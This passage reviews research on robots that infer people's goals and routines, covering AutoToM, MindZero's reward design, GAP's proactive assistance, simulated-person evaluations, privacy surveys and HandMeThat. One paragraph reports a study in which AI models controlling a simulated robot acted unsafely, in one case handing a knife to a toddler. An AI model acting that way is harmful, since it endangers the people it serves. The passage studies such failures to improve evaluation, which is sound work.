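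If the answer is too uncertain, AutoToM adds another hidden quantity or an earlier step of the timeline. It chooses between versions by their utility:

utility = −(entropy of the answer) − α × (number of hidden quantities)

*Entropy* measures uncertainty. It is 0.67 when the two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.33 when they have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If α were 0.1, adding the person's belief would be worthwhile if it raised one answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.9. It would not be worthwhile if the probability rose only to 0.65, because entropy would fall by only 0.03.

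This rule selects for confidence, so if the first version of the calculation gives a confident wrong answer, the method stops there. The language model's estimates are also rough, particularly when several hypotheses are similar, and the errors seem to build up. AutoToM was less accurate when it always used the whole timeline than when it chose which steps to include. With exact probabilities, irrelevant steps would make no difference, because they would be equally likely under every hypothesis.

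Even so, the method raised GPT-4o's score on MMToM-QA from 44.0 to 75.5 per cent. In *MindZero*, which shares several authors with AutoToM, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with newer models. Computation figures are in trillions of operations per question and aren't available for the two commercial models.

| Model | Score alone | Score with AutoToM | Computation alone | Computation with AutoToM |
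|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.8% | 54.7% | 10.9 | 177.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.5% | 67.5% | 80.4 | 389.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 67.2% | 80.2% | – | – |

AutoToM added 11 to 13 percentage points whichever model it used, so the Bayesian calculation still helps with stronger models. But AutoToM uses far more tokens. For Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, the figures correspond to about 1,400 tokens per question alone and 22,000 with AutoToM. A helper has to update its inference at every step of a task, and Zhang and colleagues left AutoToM out of their helping experiments because it was too slow.

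### Learning from actions without knowing the goal

MindZero moves the computationally intensive work into training. Zhang and colleagues wanted a small model that could take a person's actions so far and immediately list possible goals with sensible probabilities. They trained it using only the actions, without the true goals that would usually be provided, on the principle that a good guess about someone's goal should make their behaviour unsurprising.

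In the household version, the model receives a text description of the apartment and the person's actions. At the start of a task, the description might include only that the person has walked towards a kitchen cabinet, and that the cabinets contain forks, wine glasses, an apple and some condiments. The model has to propose ten goals and give each a probability. The instructions list five activities, 11 kinds of object and five destinations it can use to build the goals, and specify that all the objects in a goal go to the same place.

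A much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, then judges each proposed goal. It estimates how plausible the goal was before the person did anything, and how likely the person's actions would be if they had that goal. The reward for the whole list is

reward = Σ *q* × [log P(actions | goal) + log P(goal)] − Σ *q* × log *q*

where *q* is the probability that the small model gave to a goal, and each sum runs over all the goals on its list. The first part rewards the model for putting its probability on goals that explain the actions and were plausible to begin with. The second part is the entropy of the list, and rewards the model for spreading its probability out.

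During training, the small model writes 32 lists for the same situation. A standard method, GRPO, compares their rewards and adjusts the model to make it more likely to write lists like those with higher rewards. After training, the large judge is no longer needed.

The worked example of Bayes' rule shows why this should produce usable probabilities. In that example, one action raised the probability that the person was laying the table rather than washing up from 0.5 to 0.8. The table gives the reward for three possible answers after that action.

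| Probability given to laying the table | Reward | Reward without the entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.92 | −1.61 |
| 0.8 | −0.69 | −1.19 |
| 1.0 | −0.92 | −0.92 |

The correct posterior gets the highest reward, while complete indecision and complete certainty get equally low rewards. For any fixed set of goals, including longer lists, the reward is highest when the probabilities match those from Bayes' rule. Without the entropy term, the best strategy would be to assign all the probability to the leading goal, however small its lead.

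The formula assumes that the goals on the list are different. A model that listed table-laying twice, with a probability of 0.5 each time, would score −0.22, which is better than the honest answer. A training program therefore has to prevent duplicates. Even then, nearly identical goals, such as three forks and four forks, could make a list look more varied than it is.

The method also depends on how well the judge, Qwen3-235B, predicts human behaviour. If it wrongly predicts how people behave in kitchens, the small model will learn to infer goals that fit those errors. Although MindZero needs no labels, it requires a model of the person, as every form of inverse planning does. It uses the judge's estimates of what someone would probably do next as that model.

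### What each part of the reward contributes

Zhang and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and measured how much each resulting helper sped up household tasks. All versions were based on Qwen3-4B.

| Version | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Full method | 19.1% |
| Without the prior | 17.0% |
| With one hypothesis | 10.3% |
| Without the entropy term | 5.2% |

The prior keeps overly broad goals from scoring well. If a proposed goal includes every object in the home, any action seems to serve it, so the judge rates the actions as likely. A strict calculation would penalise such a goal, because someone with 20 things to fetch could reasonably start with any of them, so no single action would be very probable. The judge apparently doesn't make this adjustment, but it does rate it as unlikely that anyone would want 20 unrelated objects in the fridge, which gives the goal a low prior.

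With only one hypothesis, the helper commits itself to a goal too early, as the single-guess helper in *NOPA* did.

Removing the entropy term reduced performance the most. Without it, training favours certainty, as in the worked example, and a list of ten goals is little use if one of them has nearly all the probability. It is less clear why this version did worse than the one with a single hypothesis, which also relied on one goal.

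The differences come from only 16 test tasks, each run three times, and Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error. The two-point gap for the prior could easily be due to chance, but the losses of nine and 14 points are more convincing.

### Results in the simulated home

The main tests used Online Watch-And-Help and the planner from *NOPA*, so only the source of the goals differed between methods.

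| Source of the inferred goals | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7% | 17.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% | – |

A helper that pursued a random goal slowed the task slightly, with a speedup of −2.2 per cent. The untrained small models did only slightly better than no help, although they had the same planner and description of the home as the others. After training, Qwen3-4B did better than Qwen3-235B, the model that had judged its guesses. This is possible because judging whether a given goal fits the actions is easier than guessing the goal, and the small model learned from thousands of these judgements.

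The models trained on the task had an advantage over the large ones, which weren't. Their training data was 20 recordings of a simulated person, 968 steps in total, from the same simulator and four activities as the test. Zhang and colleagues report that the training and test apartments were different, but their appendix lists one apartment in both groups. They also didn't test the goal network from *NOPA*, which would have shown how much the language model adds compared with a conventional network trained on labelled data.

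The large models also ran without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, because the helper had to respond in real time. On MMToM-QA, reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score from 65.0 to 73.5 per cent, but left Qwen3-235B's at about 54 per cent while using 33 times as much computation. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so the figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. The improvement in Qwen3-4B doesn't depend on those figures.

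Llama-3.2-3B is the exception. It couldn't write its guesses in the required format, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it on lists written by the untrained Llama-3.1-8B. It learned the format but apparently also learned to make guesses as poor as that model's, and the later training didn't correct this.

After a separate round of training, the same small model answered 77.8 per cent of MMToM-QA questions correctly, against 76.2 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 72.7 per cent for Qwen3-4B. Among the untrained models, GPT-5.2 scored ten points higher than Qwen3-235B on the questions but was less useful as a helper. Choosing between two answers at one moment is a different skill from producing good guesses at every step, so question-answering scores aren't a reliable way to choose the best helper.

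The training reduces the computation needed to answer the questions. Llama-3.2-3B trained with MindZero used 4.4 trillion operations per question, about a ninetieth of what AutoToM used with Qwen3-235B, and was ten percentage points more accurate. AutoToM with Gemini-3-Flash was the most accurate overall, at 80.2 per cent. The MindZero models had trained on 4,866 two-choice questions made from the benchmark's training recordings, while AutoToM had no such training.

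### Predictions that kept changing

A second set of tests used a ten-by-ten grid with eight coloured objects. The simulated person wanted to put two of the objects next to each other, which gives 28 possible goals. The helper saw a picture of the grid and the person's path, and had to give probabilities for two candidate pairs at every step.

Two small vision-language models trained with MindZero gave speedups of 23.0 and 24.5 per cent. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no speedup. Their predictions changed so often that the helper kept turning round and had not picked anything up by the time the task ended.

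Suppose a red block is five squares to the helper's left and a blue block is five squares to its right. If the predicted goal switches between them at every step, the helper will be back where it started after ten steps. If it had consistently given red a probability of 0.6, it would have reached the red block in five steps. This can happen even when the individual predictions aren't bad. Gemini-3-Flash answered 68 per cent of two-choice questions about the same grid correctly, so it could extract some information from the picture.

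The predictions could be unstable because the evidence is evenly balanced, so that a tiny change in the wording of the input changes the answer, or because the model works out each answer without regard to the previous one. A designer could address both problems by averaging the predictions over several steps, as the robot that fetched fruit for smoothies did. The reported results don't show how much of the large models' failure averaging would have removed.

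The comparison was also uneven. Only the MindZero models were told that the person always went to the nearer object first, and were asked to name the objects in each pair in that order. This matters because the person's first few steps then give evidence about the nearer object but little about the other, and a model without this rule may keep revising its guesses about both.

The simulated person paused after every step while carrying an object, so a helper that carried one of the blocks saved more time than it would have with a person who walked normally.

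### The trial with 12 people

Twelve students took the main agent's place in the household test. They did four of the test tasks by clicking, either alone or with a helper that used the untrained Qwen3-4B, its MindZero version, or Gemini-3-Flash. The table gives the average number of steps.

| Task | Alone | Untrained Qwen3-4B | MindZero | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 56 | 51 | 50 |
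| 5 | 47 | 58 | 44 | 39 |
| 8 | 47 | 43 | 41 | 44 |
| 13 | 114 | 119 | 97 | 91 |
| Average speedup | – | 2.6% | 19.7% | 23.4% |

The untrained model slowed people down in two of the four tasks, while the MindZero version saved steps in all four. This is good evidence that a model trained only on a simulated person's actions can help real people. The MindZero version's average advantage over the untrained model was 17 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 3 to 31, if each task counts as one observation).

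Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash (*p* = 0.24) and describe the two as comparable in performance, but the trial was too small to establish that. The confidence interval runs from an 11-point advantage for MindZero to a 19-point advantage for Gemini-3-Flash. A one-sided test on the figures for the four tasks gives the reported *p*-value, and a two-sided test gives 0.49. The stronger argument for MindZero is that a model of its size could run on a home computer, without sending a record of everything the person does to another company.

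Counting steps also leaves out any time people spent waiting for the helper's next move or working out what it was doing. The reported results don't include participants' opinions of the helpers, so they can't show whether people found the MindZero helper less annoying than the untrained one.

People respond to what the helper does, which is likely to make their goals harder to infer. If a robot is already carrying plates to the table, a sensible person will leave the plates to it and fetch the forks. MindZero doesn't model how the person and the robot reason about each other. A robot that ignores this could infer that the person doesn't want plates because they aren't fetching any, and put the plates back.

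### Whether the speedups are comparable

*MindZero* and *NOPA* use the same definition of speedup, the same benchmark and the same planner, so their results appear comparable.

The tests differed, however. *NOPA* used 100 tasks from five activities, and *MindZero* used 16 from four. Both agents in *NOPA* could see the whole home, whereas *MindZero* describes its household setting as only partly observable. A few long tasks with many objects to carry could change the average by several points, because they leave more for a helper to do.

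It is also unclear how close MindZero came to the best possible result. *NOPA* reports a figure of 1.29 for the helper that knew the true goal, which can be read in two ways. The best MindZero helper achieved about a seventh or about two-thirds of that helper's speedup, depending on the reading. A fair estimate would need a helper that knew the goal in the same 16 tasks.

The 21 per cent speedup in Watch-And-Help isn't a suitable comparison either, because that helper saw a complete demonstration first. Within *MindZero*, the grid and household figures measure different things. The figures for the simulated person (19.1 per cent) and real people (19.7 per cent) are similar, but this may be a coincidence because the second comes from only four tasks.

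### When the model has to see the room

Every language model in the household tests received a written description of the home. MMToM-QA includes video, but Zhang and colleagues converted it to text before giving it to the models. As in Watch-And-Help, the models therefore didn't have to recognise people or objects from camera images, a step that can introduce mistakes.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always responded in a helpful, honest and harmless way when the researchers described a scenario in words. But when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models, brought a knife to a toddler in 30 out of 100 simulations.

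A written scenario makes the task easier for a model by stating the relevant facts. If the text mentions a toddler and a knife, the model only has to infer that the combination is dangerous. A robot has to detect that the person asking is a small child and give that fact more weight than the request, while also navigating and picking things up.

The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so 30 per cent isn't an estimate of how often a household robot would do this. The comparison does show that a model can answer written questions well and still act dangerously in the same situation. Bhamidipaty and colleagues conclude that text-only tests can substantially overestimate how safe a model will be when it controls a robot.

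The same caution applies to inferring goals. If a helper mistakes a toddler for an adult, a well-trained model will give a high probability to "wants to chop something" as the explanation for a hand stretched towards the knife block. Better calibration wouldn't correct this, because the probabilities are based on a wrong description of the scene. A helper that recognises the toddler may correctly infer that the child wants the knife, but the planners in these experiments try to help with any sufficiently probable goal. A household robot would therefore also need a way to decide when it shouldn't help.

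## Learning a household's routines and acting without being asked

Someone who makes coffee at eight every morning will probably make it tomorrow, and a robot with a record of the habit could put the mug out before they get up. The helpers in the household tests so far couldn't do this because they had to wait for the person to act first. If the person has made coffee on 27 of the last 30 mornings, a helper can start with a prior of about 0.9 that they will make it today. It can then act much sooner, but it is relying on what the person did on other days.

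### How much the robot has to work out

In *Robots That Take Initiative* (September 2026), Maithili Patel and Sonia Chernova distinguish three levels of initiative. At level 0, the robot knows both the person's goal and how they will go about it, as on a production line where the steps have a fixed order. At level 1, it knows the goal but not the person's way of working. The robot that drilled holes for screws was at this level, since it had to learn when each person wanted the drilling done. At level 2, the robot knows neither, and nobody tells it what to do.

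Level 2 is the hardest, but it is the only level where the person doesn't have to think about delegating. It also lets the robot prepare for things the person hasn't started, such as tomorrow's coffee.

### Comparing the day with and without the robot

For a robot that works all day, the speedup on a single task is too narrow a measure. Patel and Chernova instead compare the whole day with the day as it would have gone if the robot hadn't been there:

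net help = Δ*V* − Δ*C*

Here Δ*V* is the change in the total value of the goals the person achieves, and Δ*C* is the change in the effort needed to achieve them. The robot's own effort counts in principle, but researchers usually set it to zero. Net help rises if the robot saves the person work or gets something worthwhile done that they would otherwise have missed. The value of the same action can change from hour to hour, since a prepared meal is worth more to someone who is hungry.

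Suppose that fetching an object takes the person 20 seconds, and that finding one the robot has misplaced takes an extra 70 seconds (these numbers are invented). One morning, the robot correctly puts the mug, the bowl and the milk on the table, which saves 60 seconds, but it also moves the laptop to the sofa when the person needs it on the desk. The person still gets everything done, so Δ*V* is zero, but Δ*C* is 70 − 60 = 10 seconds, which leaves the person worse off even though the robot was right three times out of four. With these times, the robot has to be right more than 78 per cent of the time to save the person time on average. If the search for the laptop also made the person miss a meeting, *V* would fall as well.

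### Predicting the next move from past days

Some level 2 methods infer the person's current goal from their actions and then plan towards it, as the helpers in Watch-And-Help and *NOPA* do. These methods have to wait for a task to begin, and they miss personal variations. If someone takes cream and sugar in their coffee, a helper that treats all coffee drinkers alike can't fetch the sugar until it sees them reach for it.

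The other family of methods uses a person's behaviour on earlier days to predict which objects they will move next, without inferring their goal. The robot then moves those objects itself. *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling* (2022) introduced this approach with a neural network that learned how objects move around a home over the day. With only five days of data, it correctly predicted the locations of 11.1 per cent more objects than the methods it was compared with.

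Patel, Prakash and Chernova (2023), in *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance*, improved on this with SLaTe-PRO, a method that also uses the person's current activity and what they did earlier in the day. Someone who has already had breakfast, for example, is unlikely to have it again. They tested it on HOMER+, a set of simulated routines for three households based on patterns that people had described online. After training on 60 days of data for each household, SLaTe-PRO predicted which objects would move in the next half hour, and where to, with an F1 score of 0.57, compared with 0.43 for the earlier method.

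Regular habits were much easier to predict. Scores were 0.22 higher for activities whose start times had a standard deviation under half an hour than for those with one over an hour. In one household, the toothpaste moved at nearly the same time every day, and all the methods scored 0.97 on it. When Patel and colleagues tried SLaTe-PRO on a real robot, the user usually had an apple for breakfast but sometimes had cereal. The robot's help failed on a cereal day because nothing the user had done earlier showed which they would choose.

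Simple counting works almost as well on these data. Gonzalez, Shovo and Ayub (2026), in *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning*, looked for the longest stretch of the person's history that matched what they had just done, and counted what usually came next. This scored 0.72, against 0.74 for SLaTe-PRO on the same measure. Using GPT-4.1 to settle the uncertain cases raised the score only to 0.73. Without the person's history, GPT-4.1 scored 0.29, and zero for predicting objects, perhaps because what people generally eat for breakfast is a poor guide to what one person eats.

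The second family also has a weakness that these scores don't show. A method that has learned that the bowl moves at 8.10 and the milk at 8.20, but not that both are for breakfast, is likely to take the milk from the fridge even when the person is eating out. These methods also treat every predicted move as equally worth making.

### A test in which the person reacts

All these scores come from comparing predictions with a fixed record of what the person did. Gonzalez and colleagues made the record more realistic by adding objects moved by pets and toddlers, but a fixed record can't include the effects of the robot's own actions. If the robot puts the bowl in the wrong cupboard, the record still shows the person taking it from the right one.

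Patel and Chernova therefore built a closed-loop evaluation, in which the robot's actions change the home and the simulated person has to deal with the result. The person follows a HOMER+ routine in VirtualHome, skips any move the robot has already made, and looks for objects that aren't where they should be. If the robot does something that doesn't match the person's plans for the next two hours, a language model, GPT-4o mini, decides whether the person leaves the object, puts it back, or takes it straight to where they will need it. In a second version, a scripted person never responds directly and just picks up the bowl at the usual time from wherever the robot left it.

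The earlier methods did far worse in this test. SLaTe-PRO's F1 score fell from 0.634 on the fixed record to 0.264 with the scripted person and 0.216 with the one who reacted. STREAK, a 2025 method designed to keep learning as a household changes, fell from 0.677 to 0.296 with the scripted person and 0.002 with the one who reacted.

Patel and Chernova give two reasons why a fixed record makes a robot look better than it is. The first is that mistakes lead to more mistakes. A misplaced bowl puts the home in a state that never occurred in the training data, so the next prediction is less reliable. If a robot starts with an error rate of 10 per cent and every error raises the rate by one percentage point, it will be wrong every time after about 235 actions on average. This estimate assumes that errors do permanent damage, which is too pessimistic if the person tidies up.

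The second reason is that good help changes what people want to do. In the paper's example, a busy person always has scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. Once a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the person has time to make an omelette with vegetables. A robot trained on the old routine will keep preparing for scrambled eggs.

Helping also affects what the robot can learn. If it puts the mug out every morning, it can no longer see when the person would have done so. In a separate test with the scripted person, SLaTe-PRO only observed until the last five days, when it started helping. It then saved 24.2 per cent of the person's moves, compared with 16.6 per cent when it had been helping and learning from the results since day six.

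### How GAP combines goals and habits

Patel and Chernova's method, GAP (grounding, anticipation and planning), learns why a person moves objects and when they usually do so, using only a log of which object moved where and when.

1. GPT-4o mini divides each day's log into episodes and names them. It can create, merge and rename goals as it sees more days, so "cereal for breakfast" may become "cereal or oatmeal breakfast".
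2. For each goal, GAP builds a graph of the person's usual moves. The graph records how often one move follows another and how long after the start each one happens.
3. During the day, a particle filter keeps 1,000 guesses about what the person is doing. Each guess can include up to three unfinished goals, since people often do several things at once.
4. A small neural network uses the sequence of past goals to predict the next one and when it will start.
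5. A planner lists moves that would help with the current goal or the next one, and chooses among them.

The particle filter treats each new move as the next step of an unfinished goal, the start of a new one, or something unrelated. The unrelated option has a fixed probability of 0.001, so one odd action doesn't rule out every guess, whereas it could in *NOPA*.

The planner also learns from the person's responses. It starts by acting up to 30 minutes ahead. For each kind of move, this limit grows by about 1.7 minutes when a placement succeeds and shrinks by about 3.3 minutes when the person reverses it. The limit therefore settles where the person reverses about a third of the placements. The designers chose this target, and many people would probably want a lower reversal rate. GAP also estimates how often the person accepts each placement and becomes less likely to repeat one they have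 just rejected.

### What GAP saved

The table shows percentages of the moves the person would have made alone. "Saved" is the moves the robot made unnecessary, minus the extra moves the person needed to put things back. "Disturbed" is the moves the person still had to make, but from the wrong starting place.

| | Saved, reacting person | Disturbed, reacting person | Saved, scripted person | Disturbed, scripted person |
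|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% | 11.8% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% | 10.1% |
| Robot that knows the person's plans | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% | 8.8% |

With STREAK, the reacting person had to put back more objects than they would have moved all day without a robot. GAP saved the most work of any method without knowledge of the future, and its results were similar in all three households. The last row shows the upper limit for this test, which is well below 100 per cent because the robot acts only one time step ahead and can't preempt several moves that happen together.

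Between a quarter and a third of GAP's actions prepared for a goal the person hadn't started. These actions had lower precision than help with the current goal, at 0.53 versus 0.62 with the reacting person and 0.64 versus 0.80 with the scripted person.

Whether GAP saves work overall depends on how much extra work each disturbed move causes, which Patel and Chernova didn't try to measure. Dividing the moves saved by the moves disturbed gives the break-even point. GAP helps overall only if each disturbance adds less work than about 1.5 ordinary moves with the reacting person, or about three with the scripted person. In the laptop example, the search took as long as 3.5 ordinary moves. If every disturbance were that bad, GAP would add more work than it saved for both simulated people. For SLaTe-PRO, the break-even points are only 0.1 with the reacting person and 1.4 with the scripted person.

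### A language model in place of the person

The simulated person who reacts is more realistic than a fixed record, but a small language model following instructions generates the reactions. The choice of simulated person also greatly affects the results. STREAK saved more work than SLaTe-PRO with the scripted person but did very badly with the one who reacted.

The instructions to the language model aren't fully consistent. They allow the person to put an object back if they have "no foreseeable use for it". But in two of the five worked examples, the person has no plans for the object and leaves it where it is, and the final line allows putting things back only to prevent harm. Which of these GPT-4o mini follows affects how many moves count as undone, and so contributes to figures such as −159.9 per cent.

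GAP uses the same language model to name goals, which might have given it an advantage. This probably isn't the main reason it did well, since GPT-4o mini did worst when it chose the robot's moves by itself. GAP also saved the most with the scripted person, which doesn't use a language model. The ranking is therefore more convincing than the exact percentages.

The simulated person also can't switch STREAK off, as a real person probably would after an hour with it. They don't get annoyed or use the time they save to pursue new goals. The test is therefore much better at showing how mistakes build up than how people change their plans. Patel and Chernova say that studies with real users should check whether the language model is a good substitute for them.

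A newer study, *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), still relies on recordings. It describes a robot that keeps written notes on one user's breakfast routine at a desk. The notes divide the routine into phases, because an empty bowl needs cereal before the meal but needs to be cleared away afterwards. Each night, a vision-language model reviews the day's video and revises the notes.

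Over five days, the average delay before the system first predicted the right task fell from about five seconds to one, while systems without a memory rarely predicted any task. When the user changed routines, the system recovered after one nightly revision. But Lee and colleagues scored these predictions against labelled video frames, so wrong predictions never interfered with what the user was doing.

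### Simulated people with personalities

HOMER+ describes what people do but not why their routines differ. *COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to simulate people with their own jobs, preferences and personality scores. Each simulated day runs from 9 am to 9 pm in one-hour slots. In each slot, the person chooses an intention (a broad activity such as morning hygiene) and divides it into several tasks. The robot watches a video of the first task and guesses what would help with the rest. At the end of the day, the person tells the robot how it did.

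The robot's vision-language model suggests several possible intentions and tasks, and two trained classifiers reject those that don't suit the person or the time of day. The robot also keeps a written profile of the person, which it updates every evening. The table shows the success rate on the last day with and without the profile. The success rate is an F1-based score for the suggested tasks.

| | With the profile | Without it |
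|---|---|---|
| One person, one home, 5 days | 0.505 | 0.481 |
| One person, a new home each day | 0.465 | 0.443 |
| Three people in turn, one home, 9 days | 0.439 | 0.239 |
| Three people in turn, three homes | 0.344 | 0.206 |

The profile made little difference when there was only one person, because everything the robot had learned was about that person. With three people, the profile nearly doubled the robot's score in the shared home. What the robot learned carried over better to a new home than to a new person. Experience in four other homes raised its score in a fifth from 0.269 to 0.465, while experience with three other people raised its score with a fourth only from 0.258 to 0.343. A robot may therefore need less retraining when its owner moves house than when it gets a new owner.

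Ma and colleagues also checked their simulation against six real people, who recorded their intentions for five days. Descriptions of the week from a real person and a simulated person with the same traits had a similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.52 for mismatched pairs. When the robot worked from the real people's records, it scored between 0.32 and 0.50, close to its scores with simulated people. However, a language model had turned the recorded intentions into individual tasks, so the tasks a robot would have to help with were still simulated.

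COOPERA's score also differs from GAP's in that it measures whether the suggested tasks were right, but doesn't subtract the effort of dealing with wrong ones.

### When someone departs from their routine

A robot that knows a person's routine can also notice when something may be wrong. If someone who always leaves for work at half past eight is still cooking at twenty to nine, they may have lost track of time, and helping them cook will make them later. *Learning Long Short-Term Intention within Human Daily Behaviors* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) separates a person's short-term intention, which is what they are doing now, from their long-term intention, which is what their habits and values suggest they should be doing. The robot predicts five possible long-term intentions. If the short-term intention isn't similar to any of them, the robot asks whether the person has forgotten something.

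The researchers trained the model on days that GPT-3.5 generated for 19 personalities, based on questionnaires from real people. They then adapted it to each of eight test participants, four simulated and four real. The real participants acted out their daily lives in a virtual flat and labelled their own intentions.

The five predictions included the right long-term intention 90, 50, 96 and 89 per cent of the time for the four real participants. The second participant would find the robot hard to live with, because it could question them up to half the time when they were doing exactly what they meant to do. Sun and colleagues tested the predictions but not the reminders, so they don't report how often the robot would catch a real mistake.

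Habits can also be a poor guide to what a person values. Someone who is trying to lose weight may still eat biscuits at ten every night. A robot that assumes the routine is what the person wants will offer the biscuits, and may treat the first evening the person resists them as a sign that something is wrong.

### Help that the person doesn't need

A robot that makes someone's coffee saves them work, but they may enjoy making it themselves. Patel and Chernova's definition of cost includes preference and enjoyment, but their test gives every move the same cost, so it would count making the coffee as a success either way.

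In *Smart Help*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a helper to leave people the jobs they can do themselves. It assists a simulated person with limits on how high they can reach, how much they can lift, and how well they can open, close and switch things on and off. The helper has to infer both the person's goal and these abilities. It earns 20 points for completing one of the person's goals but loses 30 if the person could have done it alone, so it loses 10 points overall for unnecessary help.

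In one example, the person wants to cook a potato but can't open the microwave. A helper trained without the penalty opened the door and later switched the microwave off. The helper trained with the penalty opened the door and left the rest to the person.

The order of training mattered. With the penalty in place from the start, the helper completed only 18 per cent of tasks, perhaps because it could avoid losing points by doing little. When Cao and colleagues first taught it to help and added the penalty later, it completed 48 per cent, almost the same as without the penalty. Their score for how much of the help was necessary rose from 0.455 to 0.498. This gain is modest, and the score is doubtful because it is higher than the success rate in the results, which should be impossible under the published formula.

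The 30-point penalty is meant to represent the person's feelings, but no real person took part. Ability is also only a rough guide to what someone wants. A person who can cook may be exhausted and want help, and someone who has had a stroke may want to open the microwave door themselves for practice, even if it's a struggle. GAP's record of which placements a person accepts comes closer to measuring what they want, although people may accept help they dislike because refusing it takes effort.

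### What the robot has to record

To learn that someone has coffee at eight, a robot has to observe them at home for days or weeks. *Beyond Tasks* (2026) points out that a robot operating continuously may pick up more sensitive information than one that does one job at a time. The paper suggests collecting less data and processing it on the robot.

In *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences*, Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 62 people online. Of these, 66 per cent said they wouldn't let a robot clearly scan everything in their private spaces, and 78 per cent were uncomfortable with clear images of private information. Respondents preferred a camera that captures coarse images to software that blurs sharp ones afterwards. Most found 32 by 32 pixels acceptable for faces and identity cards, but they more often preferred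 16 by 16 or less.

In a second survey of 149 people, participants preferred lower resolution as the robot got closer to something private. This is awkward for a helper, which has to come close to things to pick them up. Participants in both surveys were about 27 on average and judged pictures on a screen. People who had lived with a robot for a month, or who needed one to stay at home, might answer differently.

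According to *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026), some older people, who are often the intended users, accept intrusive monitoring because it makes them feel safer, while others refuse sensors even when these could help. The paper also warns that asking for consent once isn't enough, since a resident's memory may get worse, staff change and relatives visit. *Is it always watching?* (2025), an interview study of robots in the home, notes that there has been relatively little research on privacy concerns in the wider population.

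Coarse images protect faces and documents but not the household's routine, because GAP needs no pictures once it has the log of object moves. An example day in its instructions has toothpaste at 6.20 and a wine glass at 19.30. A few weeks of such entries would show when someone gets up, how often they drink and when the home is empty, which would be more useful to an insurer than a photograph of the kitchen. In focus groups described in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), participants worried that data from elderly care centres could reach insurance companies.

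*Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* also reports that a robot's presence can change how people behave even when it isn't monitoring them. Someone who feels watched may skip a second glass of wine, and the robot will then learn a routine that differs from their usual one. If they pause the robot in the evenings instead, its designers would need to mark those hours as missing from its log. Otherwise, the robot could infer that the person does nothing after dinner and needs no help.

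## Combining observation with speech, questions and prompting actions

Suppose a person fetches a cucumber, a lettuce, a tomato, an onion and a carrot, then chops all five. These ten steps are the same for a salad or a stew. The recipes first differ at the eleventh step, when the vegetables go into a bowl for a salad or a pan for a stew.

If the two dishes were equally likely beforehand, and each step is as probable for one as for the other, Bayes' rule gives

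P(salad | ten steps) ÷ P(stew | ten steps) = (0.5 ÷ 0.5) × 1¹⁰ = 1

so the posterior for each dish is still 0.5. A better camera or planner wouldn't change this. Small differences would help, for example if people cut vegetables larger for stews. If each step favoured the stew by a factor of just 1.1, its posterior would reach 0.72 after ten steps.

A helper can work on the steps that all the possible goals share without knowing which goal the person has. But the person and the helper finish these steps sooner together, and the helper then has to wait, guess or find out more.

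### Reading an instruction in the light of earlier actions

"Could you pass that from the sofa?" is ambiguous if there are five things on the sofa. But if the speaker has been putting books into a box, they probably want a book. In *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of inference on HandMeThat, a simulated household described in text. In it, a person works towards a goal for a while, then stops and gives the robot one instruction.

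The instructions have four levels of difficulty. At level 1 they are clear, and at level 2 the robot has to infer the goal from the person's actions. At level 3 it also has to consider why the person chose those words. Suppose both a book and a coat would be useful, there are books all over the room, and the only coat is on the sofa. If the person asks for something "from the sofa", that suggests they want a book, because they could have just asked for the coat. At level 4 the robot doesn't have enough information to determine what the person wants. For example, any fruit would complete a picnic, but the person may want an apple. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), which compares Wan and colleagues' method with a newer one, says this level can't be fully resolved without strong assumptions about people's preferences.

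The method uses a small neural network with about five million parameters. One part predicts the robot's task, such as handing over a particular book, and another plans the robot's actions for that task. An optional earlier stage predicts which part of the person's plan they want help with, such as getting every book into a box. The researchers trained each stage on the true answers. In the tests, the robot had only one attempt, because otherwise it could succeed by offering one object after another. The table shows how often the robot did the right thing.

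| Level | People | GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to infer the task | Network without inference | Network inferring the task | Network inferring plan and task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 78% | 89% | 72% |
| 2 | 80% | 36% | 55% | 74% | 74% |
| 3 | 40% | 18% | 36% | 52% | 52% |
| 4 | 30% | 17% | 38% | 43% | 51% |

Inferring the task before acting helped at every level. Inferring the plan as well helped only at level 4, and it made results worse at level 1, where the robot doesn't need to know the plan.

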